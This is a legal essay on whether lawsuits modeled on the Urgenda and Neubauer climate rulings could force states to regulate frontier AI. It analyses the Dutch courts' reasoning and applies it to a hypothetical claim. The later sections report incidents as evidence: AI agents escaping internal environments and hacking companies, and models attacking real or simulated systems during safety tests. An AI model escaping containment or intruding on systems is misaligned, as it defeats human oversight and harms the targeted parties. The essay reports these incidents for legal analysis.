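# Constitutional lawsuits to make governments regulate frontier AI, on the model of Urgenda and Neubauer

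## What these lawsuits ask of a court

A constitutional lawsuit to make a government regulate frontier AI would ask judges to order the state to protect people from the technology's dangers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The idea for such lawsuits comes from climate law, where citizens have argued that a state breaks its own constitution, or a human rights treaty, when it does too little about a danger that mostly comes from others. The AI lawsuits would concern catastrophic risk. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act in ways its developer can no longer stop.

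Two climate rulings serve as the model.

On 20 December 2019, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court held that the state owed this to the country's residents under Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

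On 24 March 2021, in a case named after the activist Luisa Neubauer, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the national climate law violated fundamental rights because it lacked clear enough rules for reducing emissions after 2030. The court reasoned that the law postponed so much of the reduction that later cuts could severely restrict people's freedom. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law.

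Urgenda and Neubauer belong to a small part of climate litigation. Bookman, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Courts Decide?*, counted 3,096 climate cases worldwide by June 2025, 1,984 of them in the United States, including any case that raises a material question of climate law or climate science. Cases based on human or constitutional rights are much rarer. Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell, in *Human Rights*, put them at a little over a hundred by the end of 2022. Most of the rights-based cases that courts have decided are what lawyers call systemic, meaning that they challenge a defendant's whole effort to cut emissions rather than a single project such as a coal mine or runway. An AI suit on the same model would also be systemic, because it would challenge a state's overall approach to frontier AI rather than the building permit for a particular data centre.

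### Suing a company and suing a state

Someone who sues a company over a dangerous product has to show that the company broke a duty the law already places on it, such as a duty of care or a ban on unfair business practices. If the claim succeeds, the company pays damages or obeys an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The order binds only that company, not its competitors.

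A company suit can concern future conduct as well as past injury. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco on 12 November, four advocacy groups ask a judge to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. They seek no compensation for a past injury. This is a company suit because the defendants are companies and the duty comes from a Californian business statute.

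In a suit against a state, the state has not built a model or hurt anyone. The claimant instead argues that a constitution or a treaty obliges the state to keep people reasonably safe from what others do, and that the state knew of the danger and did too little. The attraction of such a suit is that if the claimant wins, the state must make rules for every company it can regulate, including companies not yet founded. The drawback is that the claimant is asking judges to tell a government, and often a parliament, how to do its job.

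Climate claimants have mostly accepted the drawback. Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell report that only 16 of the 112 rights-based cases filed up to May 2021 targeted corporations.

### Rights against interference and positive obligations

Most constitutional rights started out as limits on what the state may do to people, and AI already gives rise to disputes over such limits. *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!* (2026), a fundraising appeal by the German civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, seeks 50,000 euros for a constitutional complaint, in which a person asks a constitutional court to find that public authority has violated their fundamental rights. The complaint targets a planned law under which AI software would compare the faces of suspects, witnesses and crime victims with photographs from the internet. If it succeeds, the state must stop these comparisons or not begin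 them, and the judges do not have to design anything.

A positive obligation is a state's duty to act to protect a right, as opposed to a duty to refrain from violating it. For example, if the police know of a man's credible threats to kill his neighbour but do nothing, and he kills her, the state may have violated her right to life under European human rights law, even though the police did not kill her.

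Positive obligations are harder for a court to handle than duties to refrain, because there is usually more than one way to protect someone. In the neighbour's case, the police could have arrested the man, guarded the house or moved the neighbour somewhere safe, and any of these might have been enough. Governments ordinarily choose among such options, so courts tend to ask whether the state did enough and let the state decide how to act.

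An AI suit modelled on the climate cases will nearly always have to rely on a positive obligation, meaning a state's duty to act, because private companies build the AI systems. Neubauer offers one possible way round this. The claimants failed to show that Germany had breached its duty to protect them, but won because the climate law itself threatened their future freedom. Whether claimants could show that a state's AI policy does the same is a separate question from whether the state protects people well enough today.

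### The courts and the treaty

A supreme court hears the last appeal in ordinary disputes, whether over a contract, a crime or, as in Urgenda, a claim that the state has acted unlawfully. A constitutional court usually sits outside the ordinary appeals system. It mainly decides whether laws and official acts respect the constitution, and it can strike down a statute that does not. Germany has a constitutional court, but the Netherlands does not.

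The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty from 1950. All 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union, have joined it. Two of its articles matter most here:

- Article 2 protects the right to life and requires the law to protect it.
- Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states after the national courts have finished with them, has applied Article 8 since the 1990s to pollution that spoils people's homes and family lives. Climate claimants in other parts of the world have invoked a wider set of rights, which Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell say include health, property, equality and a healthy environment.

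How a claimant can use the Convention at home depends on the country. The Dutch constitution requires courts to apply treaty provisions that bind everyone and to set aside any statute that conflicts with them, but it forbids courts to review whether an act of parliament is constitutional. A Dutch claimant who objects to what parliament has done, or failed to do, therefore relies on the Convention. In Germany, the Convention ranks only as an ordinary federal statute, below the constitution (the Basic Law), so Neubauer was decided under the Basic Law. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no force in the courts until Parliament writes it into domestic law, as it did for the Convention in the Human Rights Act 1998. Even so, a British court can only declare an act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention and cannot set it aside.

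Plaintiffs with the same fear about the same AI model would therefore bring a treaty claim in the Netherlands and a constitutional claim in Germany. A win in one country would not automatically carry over to the other.

### What "regulating frontier AI" could mean

"Regulate frontier AI" is too vague for a court to write into an order. Claimants could ask for at least six more specific things.

- Risk assessment before release. A developer would have to examine whether a new model could, say, help an amateur produce a pathogen or attack a power grid, and file its findings with a public authority before anyone outside the company could use the model.
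- Independent testing. People whom the developer does not employ would run the tests, with enough access to the model to make them meaningful. The state could set up its own institute for this or approve private testers.
- Licensing. Nobody could train or release a model above a certain threshold without a permit. This reverses the usual default, under which a product is legal until someone forbids it, and it resembles the way states treat new medicines and nuclear plants.
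- Incident reporting. Developers would have to tell an authority about serious failures within a fixed time. This needs some duty to monitor as well. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. A company cannot report what it has not noticed.
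- Power to halt a model. A regulator could suspend a model's training or order its withdrawal. If a developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may hold a copy and withdrawal does little, so for such models the power would have to apply before release.
- Work towards a treaty. The state would have to try to negotiate common limits with other states. A court could demand effort here but not success, since success needs the agreement of governments over which it has no authority.

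These demands vary widely in how much they require of a judge. To order incident reporting, a court would have to make the fairly narrow finding that the state has no reliable way to learn about dangerous failures. A licensing order raises many more questions: which models need a permit, who issues it, and what level of risk is acceptable. A treaty demand involves the judge in foreign policy, where courts are usually most cautious.

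The claimant must also choose how strong an order to request. According to Wewerinke-Singh and Maxwell, courts in rights-based climate cases have issued bare declarations, found legislation unconstitutional, imposed specific emission targets and ordered states to meet targets they had already set. In an AI case, the claimant could request anything from a declaration that the state's present protection falls short to an order to have a working system of independent tests by a certain date. An order to study the danger and publish a reasoned plan would fall between the two. It would be modest, but a court could check whether the state had complied.

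### How AI differs from emissions

An emissions case centres on a number. Scientists measure greenhouse gases in tonnes, states report their totals every year, and the Dutch courts could take a percentage reduction from a range that international climate scientists had already proposed. The courts set the required reduction but left the state to choose how to achieve it, so they did not write the Netherlands' energy policy.

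AI risk has no such unit. The nearest candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model, but this measures the size of the effort and is only loosely related to the danger. Without a number, the claimant must ask the court either to order particular measures, which looks as if the court is legislating, or to order "adequate protection", which is so vague that nobody can tell when the state has complied. At first sight, this is probably the most serious difference from climate change.

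The evidence also differs. Climate claimants can point to decades of measurements and to reports that governments have approved, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. But early climate claimants had less evidence than claimants have now. In 1989 the lawyer Ralph Cavanagh warned an American federal court that unchecked fossil fuel use could bring devastating climate change. Two of the three judges dismissed this as an improbable "environmental nightmare", as Bookman and colleagues recount. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in Urgenda thirty years later, and people who worry about frontier AI do not expect to have that long. Urgenda took about six years from the first summons to the final judgment, and AI developers can release many generations of models in that time.

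Every country emits greenhouse gases, so every state can reduce its own share, and each tonne it avoids means slightly less warming. The leading AI developers, however, are concentrated in the United States and China. A Dutch or German law could control which models people sell and use there, but it might not change what a company in California trains.

The comparison with climate cases partly favors AI lawsuits. To cut emissions, a state has to change how nearly everyone heats, travels and farms, whereas a rule for frontier AI would directly affect perhaps a dozen companies. The legal argument also depends on a feature both problems share, which is that private parties create most of the danger and the state is accused of letting them.

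### Has anyone brought such a suit?

No one appears to have sued a state to make it regulate AI because of catastrophic risk. Searches of news coverage in English, Dutch and German on 6 December 2026 found no such case in any country, but they did not cover the wider web or other languages, so a little-noticed one could exist.

The suits closest in subject are against companies, whereas a claim like Urgenda's would be against a government. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the California case as an attempt to halt further development because of "catastrophic" harm, the same danger that such a claim would address. A complaint to the United Nations Human Rights Council is also against a company, but it concerns the climate. According to Nieuws.nl's *Klacht tegen OpenAI bij VN om klimaatimpact* (2026), the environmental groups ClientEarth and Leitmotiv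 accuse OpenAI of harming human rights by not limiting its climate impact.

The cases against a government both come from India, and neither is about catastrophe. In the first, the advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami asked the Supreme Court to order the central government to draw up binding rules for its own use of AI, in policing and welfare for example, and to take steps towards legislation on the subject. According to Press Trust of India's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), the judges replied on 13 August 2026 "We are not experts" and called the matter one of policy. They closed the case without giving an opinion on its merits and asked the authorities to consider Goswami's suggestions.

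The second petition went further, since it concerned private companies. Another advocate, Puneet Bhasin, asked the court to recognise a right to protect one's thoughts and decisions from manipulation by social media platforms and AI. The court refused to take up the case on 30 November 2026, according to Roy's *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*. "It is beyond our domain to work out a policy," said Justice Joymalya Bagchi, who had also sat on the August bench. In its order, the court called the issue one of "seminal importance", said it would need legislation, and told the authorities to examine a request Bhasin had already sent to the government.

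Neither decision settles whether a state has a duty to guard against AI catastrophe, because nobody asked the court that question. A court that is asked will most likely respond at first as the judges did in the second case, when they accepted that the problem was important but sent it back to the government. To get a different result, a claimant will need to explain why a failure to regulate is a breach of law that a court can identify. The Dutch courts accepted an explanation of that kind in Urgenda.

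## How the Dutch Supreme Court reached an emissions order in Urgenda

Urgenda asked the Dutch courts to make the state cut the country's emissions to 40 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, or at least to 25 percent below it. The Hague District Court ordered 25 percent in June 2015. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in October 2018 on a different legal basis, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) let it stand in the final judgment.

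### From tort law to human rights

The District Court first rejected most of Urgenda's legal grounds. It held that the environmental article of the Dutch constitution, the UN climate convention and EU climate law gave Urgenda no right it could enforce. Urgenda could not invoke the European Convention on Human Rights either, because only a victim can do so, and a foundation has no life or family life that could be harmed.

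That left tort law, which covers wrongs between private parties and, in the Netherlands, also binds the state. Under Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, a person who breaches an unwritten standard of care acts unlawfully. To define that standard, the District Court turned to a 1965 decision about a man who fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery driver had left open in a café. Judges following that decision ask how likely an accident is, how bad it would be and how hard it would be to prevent. The court used the UN climate agreements to help answer these questions, even though Urgenda could not enforce the agreements. It found that the danger was grave and the chance of it significant, and that the state had never called a cut of 25 to 40 percent an undue burden. It therefore held that a cut of less than 25 percent was unlawful, but left the state to decide whether to go further.

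The Court of Appeal held that Urgenda could invoke Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention on behalf of residents of the Netherlands, because residents can invoke those articles in a Dutch court and Dutch law lets an interest group sue on their behalf. The Supreme Court agreed (paragraphs 5.9.1 to 5.9.3).

The tort route remains open, since neither higher court rejected it. Spier (2020), in a largely supportive case note, *‘The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet’*, considers both routes sound but sees one advantage in tort. A national court can develop its own tort law, but has to stay within the Strasbourg court's case law when it applies the Convention.

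### A danger the state did not dispute

The Supreme Court takes the facts as the lower court found them and checks whether that court applied the law correctly. In this case the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts (4.1 to 4.8). The state accepted that warming beyond 2°C, or 1.5°C on newer findings, would be dangerous, and that it had to help reduce emissions. It did not challenge the finding that people now living in the Netherlands faced a serious risk of losing their lives or having their family lives disrupted. It denied only that Articles 2 and 8 obliged it to reduce emissions, and that they obliged it to cut them by 25 percent by 2020.

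This saved Urgenda a great deal of work. The judges never had to choose between rival experts on whether the danger was real.

### What Articles 2 and 8 require

The state argued that the Convention did not cover a danger as general as climate change, whose causes and effects are worldwide (5.1). The court began its answer with Strasbourg's case law on ordinary hazards, which requires a state to take suitable measures when it knows of a real and immediate risk to people (5.2.2). This duty applies to natural disasters and to dangerous industrial activities, whether or not the government runs them. In one case the court cited, gas exploded at a Turkish landfill after the authorities had known of the risk for years.

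The court held that an "immediate" risk must directly threaten the people concerned, but need not materialise within a short time. Urgenda would probably have lost if "immediate" had meant "soon". For Article 8, the court could cite a Strasbourg judgment about pollution that might appear only after twenty to fifty years (5.2.3).

The claimant also does not have to identify who will be hurt. The two articles protect the population as a whole, and if a hazard endangers a region, they protect everyone who lives there (5.3.1). The state must take preventive measures even when it is uncertain whether the harm will occur, which the court linked to the precautionary principle (5.3.2). Once a real and immediate risk exists, the state must act, but it may choose its measures, provided they are reasonable and suitable.

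The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state, and it concerns the measures a state takes, so a state that acted reasonably has not violated the Convention merely because the harm happened anyway (5.3.4). But a court may check whether the policy is consistent and timely, and it may expect the state to justify that policy with evidence (5.3.3), a requirement that proved very important in Urgenda.

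The court held that the state would clearly have to act if climate change were only a national problem. A "sufficiently genuine possibility" that the risk would materialise was enough to require action (5.6.2).

### A small share of a global problem

The court held that the state must do "its part" (5.7.1, 5.8), even though climate change is a global problem and the Netherlands causes very little of it.

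The court drew some of its reasons from international law. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, every country should act according to its responsibilities and means. A general principle also forbids states to harm one another, and when several states pollute the same river, each is responsible for its own conduct (5.7.2 to 5.7.6).

The court's other reasons were practical. If a state could excuse itself by pointing to other countries or to its own small share of emissions, every state could do the same, and nobody could hold any of them to account (5.7.7). The world can also emit only a limited amount more before warming passes a given level. Each tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more of this carbon budget, so "no reduction is negligible" (5.7.8). The carbon budget argument is persuasive, but it depends on the physical fact that greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere.

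The state had also warned that companies would move production to countries with weaker rules. The Court of Appeal rejected the point because the state had offered nothing to show that this would happen.

### How 25 percent became a legal minimum

So far the court had established a duty to do something. It acknowledged that politicians should in principle decide how much (6.2), but held that judges may find, only in clear-cut cases, that a state has fallen below the clear lower limit of its fair share (6.3, 6.6).

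To find this lower limit, the Supreme Court used the common-ground method, which interprets the Convention in light of widely shared scientific findings and international standards, even non-binding ones. The method comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008) that it could consider international instruments the state in the case had never ratified, if they showed common ground among modern societies (5.4.2). The European Court has also used scientific findings and generally accepted standards, such as the World Health Organization's noise limits in a Croatian case (5.4.3).

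The standard in Urgenda came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member states that assesses climate research. Its 2007 report contained a scenario for keeping warming to about 2°C. In that scenario developed countries would cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, compared with 1990. The court then traced what governments had done with the range (7.2.1 to 7.2.6):

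- In 2007 the UN climate conference in Bali referred to the scenario when it called for deep cuts.
- In 2010 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, met in Cancún and urged developed countries to raise their targets in line with the range.
- Conferences in Durban, Doha, Warsaw, Lima and Paris repeated the range or referred back to it.
- The EU said that a cut of 30 percent was necessary, although it committed itself to only 20 percent unless other developed countries made comparable commitments.

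None of this bound the Netherlands to a percentage, but the court treated it as common ground, which it therefore had to take into account when applying Articles 2 and 8 (7.2.11). The state objected that the range was meant for developed countries as a group. The court replied that the climate treaties rest on each country's responsibility, and that the state had given no reason why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the group (7.3.2 to 7.3.4).

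The state's own record counted against it. Until 2011 the Netherlands aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries needed to cut by 25 to 40 percent to stay on a credible path to 2°C. After 2011 the government adopted the EU's target of 20 percent and said it would catch up later (7.4.1, 7.4.2). But delay uses up the carbon budget, which makes later cuts steeper, more expensive and riskier (7.4.3). A straight line back from the government's 2030 goal implied a 28 percent cut by 2020 (7.4.5). Asked how it would catch up, the state said only that there "are certainly possibilities" (7.4.6).

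Since the state could not explain why a lower target was responsible, the court held it to 25 percent as an "absolute minimum" (7.5.1). Leijten (2020), in *Dutch Supreme Court confirms*, considers this failure to justify a lower target the most important part of the court's reasoning. That seems right, because the court never said that a state must follow whatever number the international community repeats. Spier thinks a state that properly justified a lower target might still succeed, though he expects it would be difficult.

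The dispute was also fairly narrow. At the time of the appeal, forecasters expected emissions to fall about 23 percent by 2020, with a range of 19 to 27 percent. The Court of Appeal found that much uncertainty unacceptable given the danger.

### Ordering a result but not a law

Finally, the state argued that the emissions order was in effect an order to legislate, which earlier Dutch case law did not allow. The Supreme Court said this ban exists because judges should stay out of the political decision about whether a particular law is desirable, and because a law would also bind people who had taken no part in the lawsuit (8.2.3 to 8.2.5). It concluded that both reasons apply only when a court orders legislation with particular content. A court may therefore declare a failure to legislate unlawful, and may order the state to take measures that achieve a certain goal (8.2.6).

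The emissions order was of the second type. Many of the possible measures would require new laws, but the state could still choose among them (8.2.7). The court answered the objection that climate policy is political by saying that government and parliament have wide discretion within the limits of the law, that the Convention is part of that law, and that the case was exceptional (8.3.2 to 8.3.4).

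The distinction makes the wording of a future claimant's request very important. The constitutional scholar Besselink concludes in *Rechter en politiek* that the judgment moved the boundary between courts and the legislature.

### Did the court go too far?

Critics have objected most to the number. Besselink (2022), in *The National and EU Targets for Reduction of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, points out that the range of 25 to 40 percent comes from one table in a report of nearly 3,000 pages. One of the scientists who wrote the relevant part later called the table an estimate, too weakly supported to include in the main findings, and thought a range of 10 to 80 percent would have been better science. Besselink writes that governments repeated the range at conferences as something politically desirable, never as a legal commitment.

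The criticism seriously weakens the claim that the science required 25 percent. It does less to weaken the court's argument, which also relied on what governments had endorsed and on what the Dutch government itself had believed. The court openly accepted that the target was not binding (7.1). Anyone who accepts the common-ground method has to accept that a non-binding standard can help define a binding duty, but can still dispute how much weight such a standard can carry. *De constitutioneel meer legitieme manier van toetsing*, a Dutch note on the appeal ruling, similarly objects that the switch from tort to human rights makes the basis of the ruling look more legitimate, while non-binding standards still determine what the state has to do.

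Another objection is that the Dutch judges went beyond anything decided by the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2019 had never ruled on climate change. The Supreme Court could have asked that court for an advisory opinion, but found the answer "sufficiently clear" and noted that both parties wanted a judgment before the end of the year (5.6.3, 5.6.4). Besselink doubts that existing case law could show that a cut of 23 percent violates the right to life while one of 25 percent does not. Spier, who welcomes the outcome, is also unsure that the case law covers dangers sixty or more years away. He replies that the law is a living instrument which should keep pace with society's needs.

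Other courts were also less sure than the Dutch Supreme Court. In January 2020, a month after Urgenda, a Norwegian appeal court held that the harm from new oil licences did not clearly amount to a real and immediate risk. In 2021 a Brussels court found that Belgium's climate policy violated Articles 2 and 8, but refused to set a target because that would infringe the separation of powers. In November 2023 a higher Belgian court ordered a cut of 55 percent by 2030, so the Dutch order is no longer unique.

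Besselink worries most about democracy. The lower target of 2011 had broad support in parliament, at a time when Europe's debt crisis was forcing governments to choose between climate policy, health care, education and other priorities. A court hears about only one of these interests. He notes that the same Court of Appeal later refused to order stricter measures against air pollution, which already causes thousands of early deaths in the Netherlands. In his view, the judges could have declared the state's inaction unlawful without naming a percentage. Eckes replies directly to Besselink in *The Urgenda Case is Separation of Powers at Work*, arguing that the ruling fits the judiciary's function.

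Besselink's alternative would have let the court avoid setting an arbitrary-looking threshold of 25 percent, but it would have given Urgenda a declaration whose fulfilment would be hard to check.

### What Strasbourg said in KlimaSeniorinnen

On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated Article 8, in a case brought by the KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women. Swiss law had serious gaps, including the lack of a quantified national limit on emissions, and the country had missed its earlier targets. Under the ruling, a state must set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, with interim targets, and act in good time. It has wide latitude in how it reaches these goals but little in whether it commits to them.

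The judgment supports much of Urgenda. The Strasbourg court also relied on climate science and international agreements, and it rejected the argument that a state's small share of global emissions excuses it from acting. But it did not set a percentage by which Switzerland must cut its emissions, and it was more cautious about the right to life. It said that a "real and imminent" risk under Article 2 involves some closeness in time between the threat and the harm, and then decided the case under Article 8 alone.

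In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights also tied its reasoning closely to climate change. Its earlier environmental cases had concerned harm from specific sources, such as a single factory. The court thought it inappropriate simply to apply them to a problem with countless sources around the world, so it developed a special approach, with duties expressed as carbon budgets and neutrality dates. The Dutch Supreme Court had instead started from the general law on hazards and applied it to climate change. A claimant concerned about a different danger will therefore find more useful reasoning in paragraphs 5.2 and 5.3 of Urgenda than in the Swiss judgment.

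### The Bonaire case

The Hague District Court applied both judgments on 28 January 2026, in a case Greenpeace brought for the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island of 26,000 inhabitants. According to ELAW's summary of the judgment, *Greenpeace Pays-Bas c. État des Pays-Bas* (2026), the court used the Strasbourg court's framework from KlimaSeniorinnen. It considered only Article 8, because Greenpeace had not sufficiently argued that the islanders as a group faced an acute threat to life. It then measured Dutch policy against the UN climate agreements, which it saw as reflecting an international consensus on what states owe their citizens.

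The state lost on nearly every point. It had no binding and coherent set of measures for 2030 to 2050 and had not clearly worked out how much the country could still emit. In 2016 it had adopted a plan for adapting the European Netherlands to climate change, but it still had none for Bonaire. The court found this discriminatory.

The remedy was milder than in Urgenda. According to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026), the court prescribed no specific figures. It ordered the state to write economy-wide emission targets into national law within eighteen months, with interim targets up to 2050, and to draw up and carry out an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire by 2030. ELAW reports that the court dismissed the Greenpeace requests that amounted to legislation with specific content, so the distinction from Urgenda decided part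 of the case. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) describes the remedy as "procedural and dialogue-oriented".

The government announced an appeal on 10 April 2026. Ministers considered the ruling "substantively flawed", according to a newspaper report cited in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling* (2026). The state asked the Court of Appeal to suspend its obligations in the meantime, and on 24 November the court largely refused (Gore-Langton, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026). It made an exception for aviation and shipping. Greenpeace had made no demands about those emissions, so the lower court should not have included them in its order, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026).

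The appeal is still pending. Ministers wrote to parliament on 4 December about how it would proceed, in a letter that 1848.nl's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026) reproduces. Unless a court intervenes, the state must put the new targets into law by late July 2027.

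## Applying the Urgenda reasoning to frontier AI

How far Urgenda helps people who fear frontier AI depends on what they ask for, so this section applies the ruling to an imagined lawsuit, called the specimen claim. In it, a Dutch foundation sues the state on behalf of everyone who lives in the Netherlands. The foundation asks the Hague District Court to order the state to ensure that, from 1 January 2029, no company offers a frontier model in the Netherlands before independent experts have assessed it for catastrophic risk.

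The foundation uses "catastrophic risk" to mean mass deaths or comparable harm, whether caused by someone misusing a model or by its developer losing control of it. The state may choose the assessors and could recognise tests done abroad. The court would not have to decide how dangerous a model may be.

Like Urgenda, the foundation relies on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Even if it wins on both, EU law might stop the Netherlands from adding such a requirement of its own.

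### Proving a danger the state may dispute

In Urgenda the state accepted the climate science. In the foundation's suit over frontier AI, the state would probably admit that the technology carries serious risks in general, but deny that these threaten the lives of Dutch residents in the sense the Convention requires.

The Dutch state could hardly deny that it knew about the risks. In November 2023 the Netherlands and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Netherlands also backs the International AI Safety Report, the broadest scientific review of the subject. The second edition, from February 2026, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

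A newer document, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), comes closer to what a court would want. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the UN General Assembly, assessed the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026. The panel found that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It also found that stopping the incident was no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. The state's lawyers would cite the panel's statement that it does not predict a severe loss of control, but they would also have to address its refusal to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

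The OpenAI incident was not the only one. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The center campaigns on AI risk, so a court would prefer evidence from the companies or a public body.

One such body is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project on the open internet. The institute says no harm resulted. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The state could reply that the institute had switched off the models'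 safeguards in both tests, that nobody was actively defending the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Another government has already acted on such concerns. *AISN #77* (Hiscott et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

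People inside the industry have warned of much worse. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AFP (2026) reported in September that workers at major AI companies had resigned, warning of potentially existential threats. A judge would give these warnings some weight, since the people making them know the systems and could damage the companies they work for. But these warnings are opinions, and a company may also have reasons to make its product sound powerful.

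This evidence together should be enough to show that the state knows of a danger. How serious a danger the foundation can show depends on which harm it chooses. The evidence on cyberattacks is now quite strong, because public bodies have measured what the models can do and the models have attacked real targets. For catastrophic loss of control, the foundation has a plausible mechanism and some small examples, but no case of mass death and no agreed probability. It would do well to lead with attacks on hospitals, electricity and water, which plainly threaten lives in the Netherlands, and to treat extinction as a further reason for care.

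### Does expert disagreement defeat the claim?

The state must act when it knows of a real and immediate risk. The word "immediate" poses little difficulty for the foundation, since it does not mean "soon". The requirement may be easier to meet for AI than for climate change, because most people who fear AI expect harm within years.

Showing that the risk is "real" is harder. The state could call experts who doubt the whole scenario. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology whose effects spread slowly, and that governments should prepare society for accidents and misuse instead of restricting models. The state would argue that a court cannot call a danger real when experts disagree about whether it exists.

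Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) give the fullest reply in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, though they concede that there is no scientific consensus on the threat.

1. Under the precautionary principle, as governments worded it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
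2. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. It therefore covers dangerous technologies in general.
3. It obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to. In 2011, for instance, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a state's duty of due diligence, which applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
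4. The right to life includes this duty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died.
5. States must therefore regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of AI, as the Strasbourg court requires for other dangerous activities.

The last step would give the foundation more than it asks for. Druzin and colleagues also think the "real and immediate risk" test is too narrow for a danger like AI. They trace it to a European Court of Human Rights case about whether police should have protected particular people from a particular man, and they want courts to take a precautionary approach to large, uncertain threats instead.

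The second and third steps are weak, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines the principle to the environment. James Crawford, who wrote a standard textbook on international law, describes a version in which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. Under that version, the Netherlands may regulate AI before the evidence is complete, but precaution does not oblige it to.

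The fourth step is also weaker than it appears. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution in its guidance on the right to life, but in a passage about environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. In 2022 it considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders in Australia, whose islands could become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to act.

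A Dutch claimant can rely on a less ambitious argument. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied precaution within the test of real and immediate risk, not in place of it, and said that the duty arises if it is "clear" that the risk exists (5.3.2). Precaution can therefore excuse the claimant from proving that a catastrophe will happen, but probably not from proving that a hazard exists.

In the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities, people knew what the hazard was. At the Turkish landfill, they knew that methane explodes but not when it would. Experts dispute the mechanism by which AI could cause extinction, but an AI-assisted attack on essential services is much more like the landfill. The specimen claim needs only a genuine risk to lives and homes, so the foundation can win this step even if the court remains undecided about extinction. Spending the hearing on superintelligence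 would help the state, because it would focus the case on the risk whose mechanism is disputed.

The state might also argue that the benefits of AI outweigh a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, and does not require a full weighing of costs against benefits. A Dutch court would consider the point under the rule against disproportionate burdens. Testing a few models a year is a light burden, but it would become heavier if developers responded by leaving a market of 18 million people. The state would need evidence that they would leave, which it lacked for a similar warning in Urgenda.

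### The Dutch share of the problem

The state would next argue that the leading models come from the United States and China, so nothing the Netherlands does will matter much. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in Urgenda for several reasons, not all of which apply to frontier AI.

The accountability argument does, because states can point at one another over AI as easily as over emissions.

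The court also relied on the UN climate convention, and AI has no equivalent. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address extinction, and its principles are deliberately general.

The carbon budget argument fails completely for AI, because the danger does not add up the way tonnes of emissions do. Keeping an unassessed model off the Dutch market does not make it less dangerous to people elsewhere, and someone abroad can still use it to design a pathogen that reaches the Netherlands.

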